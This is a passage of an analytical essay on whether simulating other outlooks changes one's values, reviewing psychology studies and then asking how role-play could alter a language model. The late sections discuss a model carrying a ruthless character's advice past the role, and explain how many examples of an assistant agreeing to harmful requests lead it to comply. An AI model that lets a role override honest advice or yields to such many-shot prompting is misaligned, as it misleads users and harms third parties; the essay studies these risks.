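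*Free Solo*, a documentary that Aumann cites, follows Alex Honnold as he prepares to climb a vast rock face without a rope. A viewer who has never climbed may be unable to imagine how anyone could feel calm up there, and the film can help by showing how he rehearses each move. She might then understand him well and still think he is being stupid. To make her want such a life, the film would have to make her admire it, perhaps through the beauty of the place and the pleasure he takes in doing something perfectly.

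A work of art can teach people about an experience without making them want it, and the reverse is also possible. A war film may teach its audience a good deal about combat and make them more eager to avoid it. Seeing an actor smoke teaches teenagers almost nothing about a smoker's life but may make them want to smoke. Aumann cites research on smoking in films, and says that transformations are not always for the good and that people can use art's power for immoral ends.

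Aumann also cites work on the *mere exposure effect*, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. This could be why Ruth warms to family life after reading four novels about it, even if they haven't shown her that family life is good. But a novel might also attract her by drawing her attention to something worth having that she had missed, such as the pleasure of watching a child learn to talk.

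Attraction fails if the portrayal is dull or the audience suspects that someone is trying to persuade them. Ruth could also counteract it by following each tender novel with one about an exhausted, regretful mother. That would do little against habit, since both books would have her practise a parent's responses. People may also dislike a habit they have slipped into, but they will often be glad to find themselves caring about a value that attracted them.

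### Imaginative resistance

There is also evidence that people resist some values even in imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* gives an example from the philosopher Richard Moran. Suppose a new version of *Macbeth* kept the murder of Duncan unchanged, but the audience was meant to accept that the murder was unfortunate only because it spoiled Macbeth's sleep. Audiences who readily accept witches and ghosts would baulk at this. *Imaginative resistance* is this reluctance or inability to imagine as right what one believes is morally wrong. Hume noticed it in 1757, in a passage that Morton quotes. He wrote that readers easily adopt the factual errors of another age, but need "a very violent effort" to approve of what they have long condemned.

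Philosophers disagree about whether readers who resist imagining a morally deviant claim are unable or unwilling to imagine it. In *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, Gendler (2000) argues that the main cause is unwillingness. We can suppose almost anything, but imagining requires a kind of participation that readers may refuse. Her later *Imaginative Resistance Revisited* (2006) partly defends and partly refines this account. Readers normally imagine whatever an author says is true in a story, and the paper tries to explain the exceptions, treating moral resistance as a special case. Others think that readers fail to imagine such claims because they cannot make sense of them. In *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, Liao, Strohminger and Sripada list three philosophers who doubt that the phenomenon exists.

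If Gendler's first account is right, resistance protects people only while they want it to. A reader might hold back to avoid being led into a view she would reject on reflection, but she could decide to take the risk. If she resists because she cannot make sense of the view, trying harder will not help, though learning more about the people who hold it might.

Either way, resistance would do little for Ruth. The puzzle cases all concern things that readers condemn, and she doesn't think devoted parenthood is wrong. She just doesn't share a parent's priorities. Many of the choices that interest Paul are like hers. Resistance matters more to the juror trying to understand a racist defendant.

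### Whether people really enter the outlooks they set aside

Novelists spend years imagining murderers, actors play Macbeth eight times a week, and historians reconstruct how witch-hunters understood their own actions. Few of them seem to go on to murder or persecute anyone. This is good evidence that people can simulate a repugnant outlook and then set it aside, but only if their simulations are reasonably accurate.

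Morton gives reasons to doubt that they are. Readers do feel something like empathy for Macbeth, or for Raskolnikov, who kills a pawnbroker in *Crime and Punishment*. Morton thinks this happens because a skilful author directs them to the parts of the character's motivation that resemble their own. Someone who has envied a colleague's promotion can follow a good deal of Macbeth's ambition, but the part of his outlook that she imagines may be one she already had. Morton adds that all empathy is partial in this way. In *Imagining Evil*, Morton (2010) also grants that evil actions are in a sense easier to imagine than we tend to suppose, but says that this easy kind of imagining is not what we are after.

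Morton's other invented case in *Empathy for the Devil* shows how someone might be fooled into thinking he understands a violent act. A religious man visits prisoners, including the violent husband, and tries to understand them. He remembers a taxi ride when he was late for a flight, saw from the driver's identification that the driver came from Somalia, and made a nasty remark about punctuality. He concludes that he and the prisoner did the same thing, since both used an irrelevant detail about someone to get past an inhibition, and he now feels that he understands the assault. Morton finds this suspect because a rude remark in a taxi is unlikely to give access to the emotion behind a serious beating. The wife understood her husband better, but she joined in. Morton calls the choice between her position and the visitor's one of "complicity or delusion".

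The accuracy dilemma arises here too, but from moral disapproval rather than unfamiliarity. Resistance may protect values by making the preview inaccurate. People who try to imagine taking part in an atrocity usually concentrate on the perpetrator's thoughts, leave their own ordinary surroundings in the background, and conclude that they could never do it. Morton points out that this is hard to believe given Hannah Arendt's writings and Stanley Milgram's experiments, which indicate that ordinary people will go along with terrible things in the right circumstances. A person who resists may therefore keep her values but form a false belief about herself.

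Bailey argues that good character limits what people can imagine. She starts from John McDowell's view that for a truly virtuous person, a moral requirement *silences* the considerations against it, so that they do not tempt her. Bailey, who describes herself as morally mediocre, imagines passing a stall of expensive pears whose seller is not paying attention. She might be tempted to pocket one and resist, while her virtuous counterpart would not be tempted. Bailey thinks empathy involves seeing a situation in the same emotional light as the other person, so the virtuous woman could not fully empathise with a pear thief. She might be able to imagine wanting a pear very much, but she would miss the special appeal of a pear she is not supposed to have.

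Virtuous people could still predict what thieves will do by studying how thieves behave, but Bailey thinks they would lose another kind of understanding. Suppose she is settling down to watch television when a friend calls to remind her that she promised to help with moving house. She feels irritated and knows that she shouldn't. When she tells another friend about it, she wants more than to hear that people like her often feel this way. She wants the friend to see why staying on the sofa was so appealing. In reply to Bailey, Sofroni (2025) asks in *Empathy and virtue* why the virtuous should mind being unable to share flawed reactions. Kyprianidou (2024), in *On the Road to Virtuousness*, defends empathising with certain vicious characters in fiction on both moral and epistemic grounds.

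Bailey suggests how people might enter another outlook accurately. In *Empathy, sensibility, and the novelist's imagination*, she considers Peter Goldie's objection that we distort other people's characters when we simulate them. A bold person has to ask herself how a timid person would see a bouncing puppy, whereas a timid person is frightened of it without asking. Bailey replies that each of us may have several *sensibilities*, or patterns of feeling and concern. One is our "home" sensibility, perhaps the one we endorse or the one that governs most of our decisions, but we slip into others, much as we move in and out of moods. An optimist could use her own melancholy streak to understand a gloomy friend. In support, Bailey cites the novelist Zadie Smith's remark that she has always had many contradictory voices in her head.

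If this is right, novelists may stay the same because they are drawing on sensibilities they already have, so their example is little evidence about the risk of simulating a really new one. The same idea suggests a danger for Ruth that Bailey does not discuss. She may already have something like a parental sensibility, which comes out when her nephew is ill. Every Sunday she spends in it could make it easier to return to, until she bases more of her decisions on it than on her old one. She would then usually act on different values without having acquired any new ones.

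### What the routes predict

These routes can operate together, but they lead us to expect different results from an experiment:

| Route | What should strengthen the effect | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Many sessions, especially if people act the part aloud | Quick reactions, even ones the person dislikes in herself |
| Contagion | Vivid imagining, even in a single session | Feelings and expectations, probably for a short time |
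| Lost inhibition | Grasping how someone brought herself to act | Readiness to do that one thing, with no higher opinion of it |
| Attraction | An appealing portrayal, whether or not it is accurate | What the person wants, and often what she wants to want |

Suppose a psychologist recruits people who do not want children and randomly assigns them to imagine a parent's life from either a charming account or an equally detailed but plain one. If only the charming account changed what people wanted, attraction would be the most likely explanation. If both accounts had the same effect and it was gone by the next day, contagion would fit better. To look for habit, she would bring people back weekly for several months and compare those who spoke as the parent with those who described one.

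To study resistance, the psychologist would need a different measurement. She would choose an outlook that her participants find repugnant and test how well they can predict the choices of people who hold it. If those who resist most change least but also predict worst, their values are safe because they never got far in imagining the outlook. Language models that write unconvincing villains raise a similar question. If some people predict very well and still do not change, that would count against the dilemma. But people can also predict well without imagining the outlook from the inside, as Bailey's virtuous woman shows. The psychologist would therefore need a comparison group who had only read the facts, to find out whether imagining the outlook had taught the others anything more.

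## Do people change after simulating someone else?

Psychologists have tested whether simulating someone else changes people by asking them to rate themselves, imagine another person, and then rate themselves again. This is quicker than testing whether people who do not want children change after repeatedly imagining a parent's life, which would take months. Gilead, Boccagno and colleagues (2016), in *Self-regulation via neural simulation*, found that when people take another person's perspective on an event, their own negative feelings come to resemble what they presume the other person feels. That effect might vanish as soon as people stop imagining, so researchers have to measure them afterwards to see whether it lasts.

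### Forty-two memories and a friend

*Simulating Other People Changes the Self* (Meyer, Zhao and Tamir, 2019) reports eight studies on this question. For Study 1, the researchers recruited 185 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants recalled 42 events from their lives, half good and half bad, such as a time they received good news. They marked how they had felt on a sliding scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The scale showed no numbers, so that participants couldn't memorise an answer and repeat it later.

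Each participant then named a friend whose personality, tastes, beliefs and values were similar to their own. For 14 of the events, participants marked how this friend would feel in the same situation. For another 14 they did the same for "the average American", and for the last 14 they imagined nobody. Finally, they recalled all 42 memories again and marked how each had felt.

Suppose Ruth takes part, and her marks translate into numbers from 0 to 100. She gives her memory of receiving good news a 70. She thinks her friend Nadia would feel better than that about good news, and gives Nadia an 80. When Ruth returns to her own memory, she gives it a 74. Her distance from Nadia has shrunk from 10 points to 6, so she has converged on Nadia by 4 points. In general, if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are her ratings of herself before and after, and $t$ is her rating of the other person (the *target*), then

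$$\text{convergence} = |s_1 - t| - |s_2 - t|$$

If Ruth had rated her memory 66 the second time, her rating would have moved just as far, but away from the target, so her convergence would have been −4. Small random movements towards and away from the target cancel out when averaged over many events.

In the real study, the average distance between participants and their friends fell from 11.34 points to 9.34, a drop of about 18 per cent. The distance to the average American fell from 22.89 to 21.97, a drop of only about 4 per cent.

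These papers report effect sizes as *partial eta squared*, the share of variation an effect explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. The before-and-after difference in Study 1 had a value of .21, which psychologists usually consider large. But a shift of one or two points can produce a high value if most people make it, so the value shows that the change was consistent but is a poor measure of how much any participant changed.

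People's answers shift somewhat whenever they answer the same question twice. For events in which participants had imagined nobody, ratings changed by an average of 2.97 points, up or down. The average change was 2.90 points when they had imagined the average American and 4.00 when they had imagined their friend. So imagining a friend added about one point to the change that comes from answering twice.

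### A newsreader, a skyscraper and people one dislikes

Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern when people rated their own personalities. In Study 2a, 180 participants judged how well 60 traits, such as "charming" and "unreliable", described them. They then judged a similar friend on some of the traits and Walter Cronkite, a former American television newsreader, on others. The distance between their ratings of themselves and of the friend fell from 15.78 to 13.85, and the distance for Cronkite fell from 19.33 to 18.21. Participants who felt more similar to the person they imagined converged more with that person.

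In Study 2b, 201 participants rated physical traits, such as "clean" and "symmetrical", and the dissimilar target was the Empire State Building. They moved slightly towards the building too, from 34.92 to 33.98. Meyer and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that rating themselves first had kept participants' self-knowledge unusually active. Part of the effect may instead have nothing to do with taking up anyone's perspective. Someone who has just thought about how symmetrical a skyscraper is may use the word "symmetrical" a little differently when she next rates herself.

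Two further studies make it less likely that this explanation accounts for all the results. In Study 5, 177 people described their memories in written paragraphs instead of moving a slider, and a computer program compared the wording with how they had described a friend or the average American in a similar situation. The similarity rose by a tiny amount, from .16 to .18, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match in meaning.

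In Study 6, 401 people imagined two people unlike themselves, one they liked and one they disliked. They moved 1.71 points closer to the liked person and 0.94 points closer to the disliked one, so disliking someone seems to have weakened the effect without removing it. A juror who tries to understand a racist defendant might therefore also change. However, the participants were imagining how an unpleasant acquaintance would feel about good news or a rejection. Imaginative resistance might protect people better when they try to see the appeal of someone's worst opinions.

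### Ruling out a simple anchor

People's judgements often drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. If Ruth has just placed a mark at 80 for Nadia, her next answer might move towards 80 even if how she thinks of herself hasn't changed.

In Study 3, Meyer and colleagues tested this by giving 168 participants a short description of an invented person, presented as an earlier participant. The description included the person's religion, politics and interests. For half of the 28 events, participants imagined how the person would feel and marked the scale themselves. For the other half, the scale already showed what was supposedly the person's own answer, and participants only had to click on it. The researchers placed these marks so that the distances matched those for the events participants had imagined.

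Participants' average distance from the target fell from 10.46 to 8.91 when they had done the imagining. It rose from 10.46 to 11.53 when they had instead clicked on a ready-made mark, so clicking on a mark is not enough to produce convergence.

Meyer and colleagues suggest that the ready-made marks may even have pushed people away from the target, but random variation in people's answers offers a simpler explanation. The researchers placed each mark at random on one side or the other of the participant's first answer. Suppose Ruth first answers 50, the mark is at 40 or 60, and her second answer varies at random to 53. Her distance from the mark is now 13 or 7, so the average is still 10. If her answer moves by more than the original gap, say to 65, the distance is 25 or 5, and the average rises to 15. Random variation can therefore increase the average distance in this condition but never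 reduce it.

The test also doesn't rule out one kind of anchoring. Meyer and colleagues designed it around earlier research in which people adjusted away from numbers they had produced themselves, but not from numbers that someone gave them. An estimate that Ruth produces herself might therefore anchor her in a way that a mark she is given does not. This effect would be hard to separate from simulation, because anyone who imagines how Nadia feels also produces an estimate of it.

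The same study is evidence that an inaccurate preview can change someone, because its participants moved towards their own picture of a person who did not exist. In the other studies, participants moved towards their picture of a real friend, but nobody asked the friends how they would have felt, so those pictures may or may not have been accurate.

### Two days later

Meyer and colleagues also had people return about a day after the simulation. Of the 310 who began Study 4a, only 136 came back, and their average distance from the people they had imagined had fallen from 13.71 to 12.99. In a repeat of the study, 256 people returned. The researchers again report convergence, but the averages they give show the distance increasing, from 11.63 before to 12.27 after. The labels may have been switched. People did not converge reliably more on a friend than on the average American in either study.

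Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir (2022), in *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge*, repeated the procedure with remembered events and extended the delay to 48 hours. They used different participants for each delay:

| When people rated themselves again | Participants | Distance before | Distance after | Points closed | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight away | 184 | 12.65 | 10.93 | 1.72 | .275 |
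| After 24 hours | 152 | 13.24 | 12.59 | 0.65 | .063 |
| After 48 hours | 373 | 12.79 | 12.49 | 0.30 | .011 |

The paper's title calls the changes durable, and the effect was still statistically significant after 48 hours (p = .038). But by then it was less than a fifth of its immediate size, and it was not significant for either the friend or the average American when the researchers analyzed each separately. I take this as reasonable evidence that some change lasts overnight, and weak evidence that any lasts longer.

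This looks more like imaginative contagion than like Plato's habits, since a single session was enough and most of the effect soon faded. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues suggest that small shifts might build up, because people think about others so often. Whether they do depends on how quickly each shift fades. If Ruth's Sunday shift kept shrinking at the rate in the table, almost none of it would remain for the next Sunday's shift to add to. Repetition might slow the fading, but participants in these studies imagined other people in only one session.

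### Why imagining Nadia might revise Ruth

Meyer and colleagues call the effect *simulation-induced malleability* and propose this explanation. Ruth wants to work out how Nadia would take a romantic rejection, so she recalls how she took one herself and adjusts for Nadia being tougher. While Ruth's memory is active it is open to revision, and it shifts toward the tougher reaction she imagines for Nadia. When she next recalls the rejection, she remembers it hurting a little less.

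The model for this is the *misinformation effect* in memory research. People watch a film of a car going through a red light, then read a sentence that mentions a yellow light. Many later remember the light as yellow. In the simulation studies, Ruth would supply the misleading sentence herself.

The competing explanation is that people have a *working self-concept*, the part of their self-knowledge that is active in a particular setting. A woman may think of herself as more professional at the office than at home, without changing each time she travels between them. If imagining Nadia only brought Ruth's tougher side to mind, the effect should disappear once she got on with her day. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues take the 48-hour result as evidence against this. They acknowledge that returning to the same study could have brought back the same frame of mind, but point out that participants'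 moods and recent experiences would have differed.

If self-knowledge becomes open to revision, a change in one trait should spread to others with similar meanings. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues had 185 people rate themselves on traits such as "kind", and then rate a friend on either the same word or a synonym such as "compassionate". Their self-ratings moved toward their ratings of the friend by about 1.5 points in both cases. Among 172 English-Spanish bilinguals, the shift was 2.12 points when they rated the friend on the word in the same language and 2.41 when they rated the friend on its translation.

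A further study with 199 people included a control in which some participants rated themselves and the friend on unrelated traits, such as "funny" for themselves and "clean-shaven" for the friend. The average distance between the two ratings hardly changed, from 36.25 to 36.22. If people simply gave more moderate answers the second time, they should have moved closer to these unrelated ratings as well. The control therefore rules out that explanation, which the anchoring test could not, and makes it less likely that people just repeat a position on the slider.

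*Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept* (Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies that tested the explanation. People changed more after imagining others who were similar to them, and the changes again spread to traits close in meaning. Older adults, who are less likely to draw on self-knowledge when thinking about others, changed less. These results fit the explanation, but the studies varied self-knowledge only indirectly. Older adults might also have changed less for other reasons, such as having more settled views of themselves.

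The evidence on similar others does not consistently support this explanation. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues found equal convergence on friends and on the average American, even with no delay. They suggest this may be because many of their participants lived outside the United States and felt more similar to the average American than Americans did. This is doubtful, since participants in their first study rated their similarity to the average American at 34 on average, compared with 50 in Meyer and colleagues' Study 1.

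### Readers who take on a character

Ruth thinks of Nadia as a separate person. A reader absorbed in a novel may stop thinking of a character that way. In *Changing Beliefs and Behavior Through Experience-Taking*, Kaufman and Libby (2012) define *experience-taking* as spontaneously assuming a character's identity and simulating the character's thoughts, emotions, goals and traits as if they were one's own. They contrast it with ordinary perspective-taking, in which people start from themselves and estimate how someone else would react. Of the experiments described here, theirs come closest to what this report calls first-person simulation.

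They expected readers to do this more easily when they were thinking less about themselves. In their second study, 53 students read a first-person story about a shy student who goes to a party, dreads singing karaoke and slips away early. Before the story, half of them read that the researchers had no interest in them as individuals and had given them a code number. These students agreed more with statements such as "I felt I could get inside the character's head." They also rated themselves as more introverted, averaging 5.87 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.91 for the others.

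The code number might have made people feel withdrawn without any help from the story. The third study, with 123 students, dealt with this by using three different stories, about an introvert, an extrovert and a student doing his morning routine. Some students read in front of a mirror, which tends to make people think about themselves. For the others the mirror faced the wall. Afterwards they rated their own introversion, with higher numbers meaning more introverted:

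| Story about | Mirror facing the wall | Mirror facing the reader |
|---|---|---|
| An introvert | 4.70 | 3.44 |
| An extrovert | 2.93 | 3.66 |
| A morning routine | 3.03 | 2.77 |

Kaufman and Libby conclude that the mirror stopped readers from taking on the character's trait. The introvert row supports this well. Without a reflection, people who read about the introvert rated themselves much more introverted than people who read about the morning routine.

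The row for the extrovert is harder to interpret. Readers with no reflection rated themselves almost exactly as the morning-routine readers did, so there is little sign that they took on the character's outgoing nature. Only the readers who could see themselves differed, and they rated themselves as more introverted, perhaps because they felt quiet compared with the character. Each combination of story and mirror position also had only about twenty students, and differences this large in such small groups often shrink when researchers repeat a study with more people.

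This research conflicts with the explanation of simulation-induced malleability. Schneider and colleagues report more change when people draw on more self-knowledge, while Kaufman and Libby report more change when the self is less active. Both findings could be right if they involve different processes. Ruth might change slightly when she uses her own memories to work out how Nadia feels, because those memories are open to revision. She might also change when she is absorbed in a novel about a mother, because for an hour she sets aside her own memories and uses the character's. But she can't use a theory that explains change in either case to predict which exercise is riskier.

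### From ratings to votes and attitudes

In their later studies, Kaufman and Libby went beyond trait ratings to measure behaviour and attitudes. In Study 4, students read a story about a student who votes on Election Day. The researchers varied whether the character narrated the story and whether he attended the reader's own university. Later they asked the students whether they had voted. According to PsyPost's *Losing yourself in a fictional character can affect your real life*, 65 per cent of those who read a first-person story about a student at their own university said they had, compared with 29 per cent when the first-person story was about a student at another university.

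This is a striking difference for one short story, and it appeared in what people said they had done outside the laboratory. But people who have just read about a conscientious voter might exaggerate their own conscientiousness. Even if the story did get more students to vote, it may not have changed their values. Most students probably approve of voting already, and the story could have made it easier to picture the trip to the polls or remember the date.

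Studies 5 and 6 involved attitudes that are closer to values. Heterosexual participants read a story about a gay man, and white participants read one about a Black man. Readers who learned the character's sexuality or race late in the story entered further into his experience, stereotyped him less and expressed more favourable attitudes towards his group than readers who learned it early. The order mattered because they had already taken up his outlook before they had a reason to keep their distance. This suggests that some resistance to imagining another outlook depends on knowing in advance whose it is. Ruth always knows that she is imagining a parent, but a novel about an ambitious traveller who only later becomes a parent could get round any reluctance she has.

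Imagining an action may change what people do even when they don't imagine it from the inside. In *Picture Yourself at the Polls*, a 2007 paper that Libby co-wrote, registered voters in Ohio pictured themselves voting in the 2004 presidential election, either through their own eyes or as an observer would see them. Those who took the observer's view had stronger pro-voting attitudes afterward and were more likely to vote, possibly because seeing oneself from outside makes an action look like evidence of what kind of person one is. Both groups were imagining themselves, which is different from learning facts about other voters. So Ruth should not assume that picturing herself pushing a pram is harmless just because she pictures it as an observer would see it.

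Other research also suggests that imagining changes people, though mostly in their intentions and how they describe themselves. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues cite studies in which people who imagined drinking soda raised their estimates of how much they drank, and people who vividly imagined climate change did more for the environment. Meyer and colleagues cite research in which imagining helping someone increased people's intention to help, but also findings that imagining an experience partly satisfied the wish to have it. Ruth's Sundays with an imaginary child could therefore leave her wanting a real one slightly less.

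PsyPost's *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time* describes work by Strandberg and colleagues, who concluded that false beliefs and *confabulation* can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes. People confabulate when they sincerely give invented reasons for what they think or do. The researchers did not study simulation, but Ruth may do something similar if she speaks as the parent and has to explain why she turned down the job in Lisbon. She would be making up reasons, and some of them might persuade her.

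### How much weight the studies can bear

Tamir co-wrote all three papers on simulation-induced malleability. The later papers are useful replications because they add new participants and better controls. But an independent team might make different choices about targets, ratings and exclusions.

A related finding about fiction has mostly failed to replicate, which is a reason for caution. In 2013 a study in *Science* reported that reading literary fiction for 20 minutes improved *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* lists six attempts to repeat the study, of which four failed, one gave mixed results and one succeeded. Penn Almanac's *Failed Replication Shows Literary Fiction Doesn’t Boost Social Cognition* describes one of the failures, in which researchers from several universities used the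 original materials and methods. Kaufman and Libby's claim is different, since taking on a character's shyness does not require any new skill, but it is also based on the effects of a single short text.

Participants may also give the answers they think researchers want (*demand effects*). Someone who rates herself, then a friend, then herself again may well guess that the study is about whether the friend influences her. She would find it hard to act on that guess across 42 events without visible numbers, and harder still when the friend's traits are in Spanish. The stories are more open to this problem, because a student who reads about a shy person and then answers ten questions, most of them about shyness, has a fairly good clue to what the researchers are testing.

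A bigger limitation is that participants in the simulation studies only rated how they had felt in the past or how well adjectives described them. They did not decide whether to take a job, leave a church or have a child. Ruth might remember her graduation as a little happier, or call herself slightly more patient, without caring any more or less about her career. By the definition of a value set used here, hers would not have changed. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues tested delayed effects only on memories, and say that ratings of traits, which are usually more stable, might return to normal sooner.

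Even so, changed memories can affect a decision about values. Ruth judges how much she would miss travelling partly by recalling how happy it made her. Suppose she imagines her sister alone in Lisbon, homesick and bored, and afterwards remembers her own trips as lonelier than they were. She still values happiness as much as before, but she expects less of it from travelling. This lowers the $v$ she gives to a life without children in the expected value calculation. She would probably not notice, because she would think she was just consulting her experience.

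Rubin-McGregor and colleagues report that the typical immediate shift was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and say this should comfort people who hope to stay much the same. If core values moved by a similar amount, which the researchers did not test, only very close decisions would change. But a few people may have changed much more than the average, and people most absorbed in imagining a new life may differ from the average participant in an online study.

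### Whether a future self has a stronger pull

Imagining her later self seems especially likely to change Ruth. They share a childhood, a sister and many tastes. If people change more when they imagine someone similar, imagining her later self should change Ruth more than imagining Nadia does. Ruth may also like her later self, and participants converged more on people they liked. Meyer and colleagues leave the question of whether imagining a future self has the same effect to future research. If it does, they expect the effect to be stronger for people who feel more similar to that self.

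But people also have less room to change when they simulate someone similar to themselves. In Study 1, people closed a larger share of the gap between themselves and a friend, but the initial gap was only half as wide. Simulating a later self exactly like Ruth could not change her at all, because there would be no gap to close.

People may create such a copy without meaning to. Woo and Mitchell (2020), in *Simulation*, asked 193 people across three studies to judge how well 100 statements, such as "enjoy singing in the shower", applied to themselves and to two strangers. The strangers belonged to different groups, based on politics, whether their birthday fell on an odd or even date, or an invented personality type. The more similar people felt to a stranger, the more they assumed that the stranger shared their attitudes, even on matters unrelated to the group. This often helped, since people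 judged a group's attitudes more accurately when they felt more similar to the stranger who represented it. But Woo and Mitchell also found preliminary evidence that people with unusual attitudes did not allow for being unusual.

Ruth may likewise assume that her later self shares her tastes, and where she does, the preview gives her no different tastes to move toward. She is more likely to shift where she imagines a real difference, such as her later self being glad to spend a weekend at home. Because she is similar to her later self, that shift might be larger than if she had imagined a stranger.

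## What in a language model could playing a character change?

Before running any experiment, engineers can list the places where playing a character could change a language model. Psychologists had to question people again a day or two later to find out whether imagining a friend had changed them.

Suppose a novelist called Omar asks a chat model to play a ruthless trader. For fifty turns the trader boasts about misleading clients and explains why pity is bad for business. Omar then asks the model to drop the role and advise him, as itself, on whether to tell his elderly neighbour that the watch she is selling for £40 is worth about £2,000. The trader would have told him to pay the £40 and keep quiet, while the Assistant, if asked at the start of a conversation, would very probably have told him to be honest with her. If the advice at turn 51 leans towards the trader's, something must have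 carried the role forward.

### Where the trader could leave a trace

Playing a character most obviously changes the context. When Omar asks about the watch, the text the model reads still includes the trader's fifty turns, because his request to drop the role only added a line. The effect can last as long as those turns stay in the context, and Omar can remove it by asking his question in a new conversation. If a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the application may cut the oldest turns or replace them with a summary, which could preserve the trader's outlook in a single sentence.

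The activations are the numbers through which the trader's lines affect the advice. They last only while the model is working on the conversation, and a computer could recalculate them from the same text and weights. If Omar deletes the fifty turns and asks again, the new activations will have no trace of them. But the same transcript might change the activations a lot or hardly at all, and engineers can also change them directly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found directions in the activations that correspond to different characters. They made models behave more steadily by keeping the activations within a normal range, without changing the conversation.

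Some applications also save notes for later sessions. After a model plays the trader, an application might store the line "Omar likes blunt advice that puts profit first" and insert it at the top of his next conversation. The note lasts until someone deletes or overwrites it, and it usually affects only Omar's conversations. It can mislead because, unlike the transcript, it omits his request for a fictional trader. According to *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026), a news item from MIT EECS, the context of long conversations can lead a model to mirror its user's viewpoints. That finding concerns the user's own views, so it is only indirect evidence about a role the user invented.

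A conversation of any length leaves the weights unchanged unless someone trains the model on the transcript. If a developer does, any effect appears in every conversation with the new weights, including other people's. The developer can remove the effect completely by restoring a saved copy of the old weights. Further training may counteract it, but nobody can simply find the numbers responsible among billions and delete them. Omar couldn't undo it by deleting the chat from his account after the training.

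These carriers fit into one expression for how likely the model is to give a particular piece of advice:

$$P(\text{advice}) = p_w(\text{advice} \mid n, h, q)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $n$ for any saved notes, $h$ for the earlier turns of the conversation and $q$ for the question. The activations do not appear because they are steps in the calculation. In a fresh conversation $h$ is empty. If there are also no notes and nobody has retrained the model, the expression reduces to $p_w(\text{advice} \mid q)$, the same as if the trader had never spoken. Omar may still get different answers on two attempts, because models generate words partly at random, but the trader does not affect either answer.

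### The role-play account

Whether playing the trader changed "the model" depends on what "the model" means, as well as on where a trace could be. It can mean the network, which can write thousands of characters; the Assistant, which is one of those characters; or Omar's particular conversation.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing chat models as playing roles, so that people can use everyday psychological words about a model's behaviour without attributing to it human characteristics it lacks. For example, when a chatbot appears to deceive someone or to be self-aware, we can describe it as playing a character who deceives or is self-aware.

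On this account the Assistant is also a role. When Omar asks the model to answer "as itself", he is asking for a different character, and there is no performer behind the trader with opinions of its own. Callous advice at turn 51 would show that the network had not fully switched roles, but not that it had come to care more about money, since it had no attitude to money before.

The account also casts doubt on whether there is ever a single character to change. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of Twenty Questions, in which an honest player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model can answer the questions without having selected an object, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that fits the earlier replies equally well. In Shanahan's later wording, which *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes, a model maintains "a distribution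 over possible characters". After fifty turns, Omar's transcript fits both a good-natured assistant who is skilled at playing villains and an adviser who means every word. The network has not selected either one, so Omar might get the honest advice on one attempt and the callous advice on the next.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into an account of how training produces the Assistant. They work at Anthropic, which makes the chat model Claude, and say they are naming an idea others had already discussed. In *pre-training*, a network learns to predict text of every kind, and to do this well it has to model the people and characters who produce the text. In *post-training*, developers refine one of those characters, the Assistant, by rewarding some of its replies and discouraging others.

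*The persona selection model* describes this in terms of probability. Pre-training gives the network a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and each training example makes some more likely and others less likely. Training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the text of a conversation narrows further. The paper does not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character in every context.

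This can be made concrete with just two hypotheses, that the Assistant is helpful or that it is callous:

$$\frac{P(\text{callous} \mid \text{reply})}{P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{reply})} = \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{callous})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{helpful})} \times \frac{P(\text{callous})}{P(\text{helpful})}$$

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is callous start at 1 to 99 (the numbers here are invented). If it gives a ruthless reply that nobody asked for, and a callous character is 20 times as likely to give that reply, the odds rise to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 per cent. But if Omar has asked for a ruthless trader, a helpful Assistant would write much the same lines as a callous one, so the reply does not change the odds. Marks and colleagues make the same point about training by comparing a child praised for bullying, who learns to bully, with a child praised for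 playing a bully in a school play, who learns to act.

The protection may not be complete. If a callous character were just 10 per cent more likely to write each of the trader's lines, fifty lines would multiply the odds in favor of the callous hypothesis by $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, making it slightly more likely than the helpful one. This overstates the danger, because lines by the same trader are not independent pieces of evidence, and no one has shown that networks do this arithmetic exactly. But something similar happens when a prompt contains many examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests. The Assistant then often agrees to the next one, and the essay explains this by saying that the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

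Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of aims in the system, and describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system on which characters run, and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. If the first view is right, Omar needs to worry only about which character is advising him. If the second is right, the trader and the Assistant are both masks, and he would learn little from either about the creature wearing them.

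One of their experiments complicates the idea of a neutral operating system. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in a user's voice, in which the user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless calculation about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. When the model filled in the result, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, it favoured whichever result led to the task that the Assistant prefers. Before post-training, the same network usually gave each result a probability of about half. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text written in someone else's voice, and they may affect the trader too, for example by making him a little less ruthless than Omar asked for. The researchers do not think that such results settle which view is right.

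### An Assistant with little to return to

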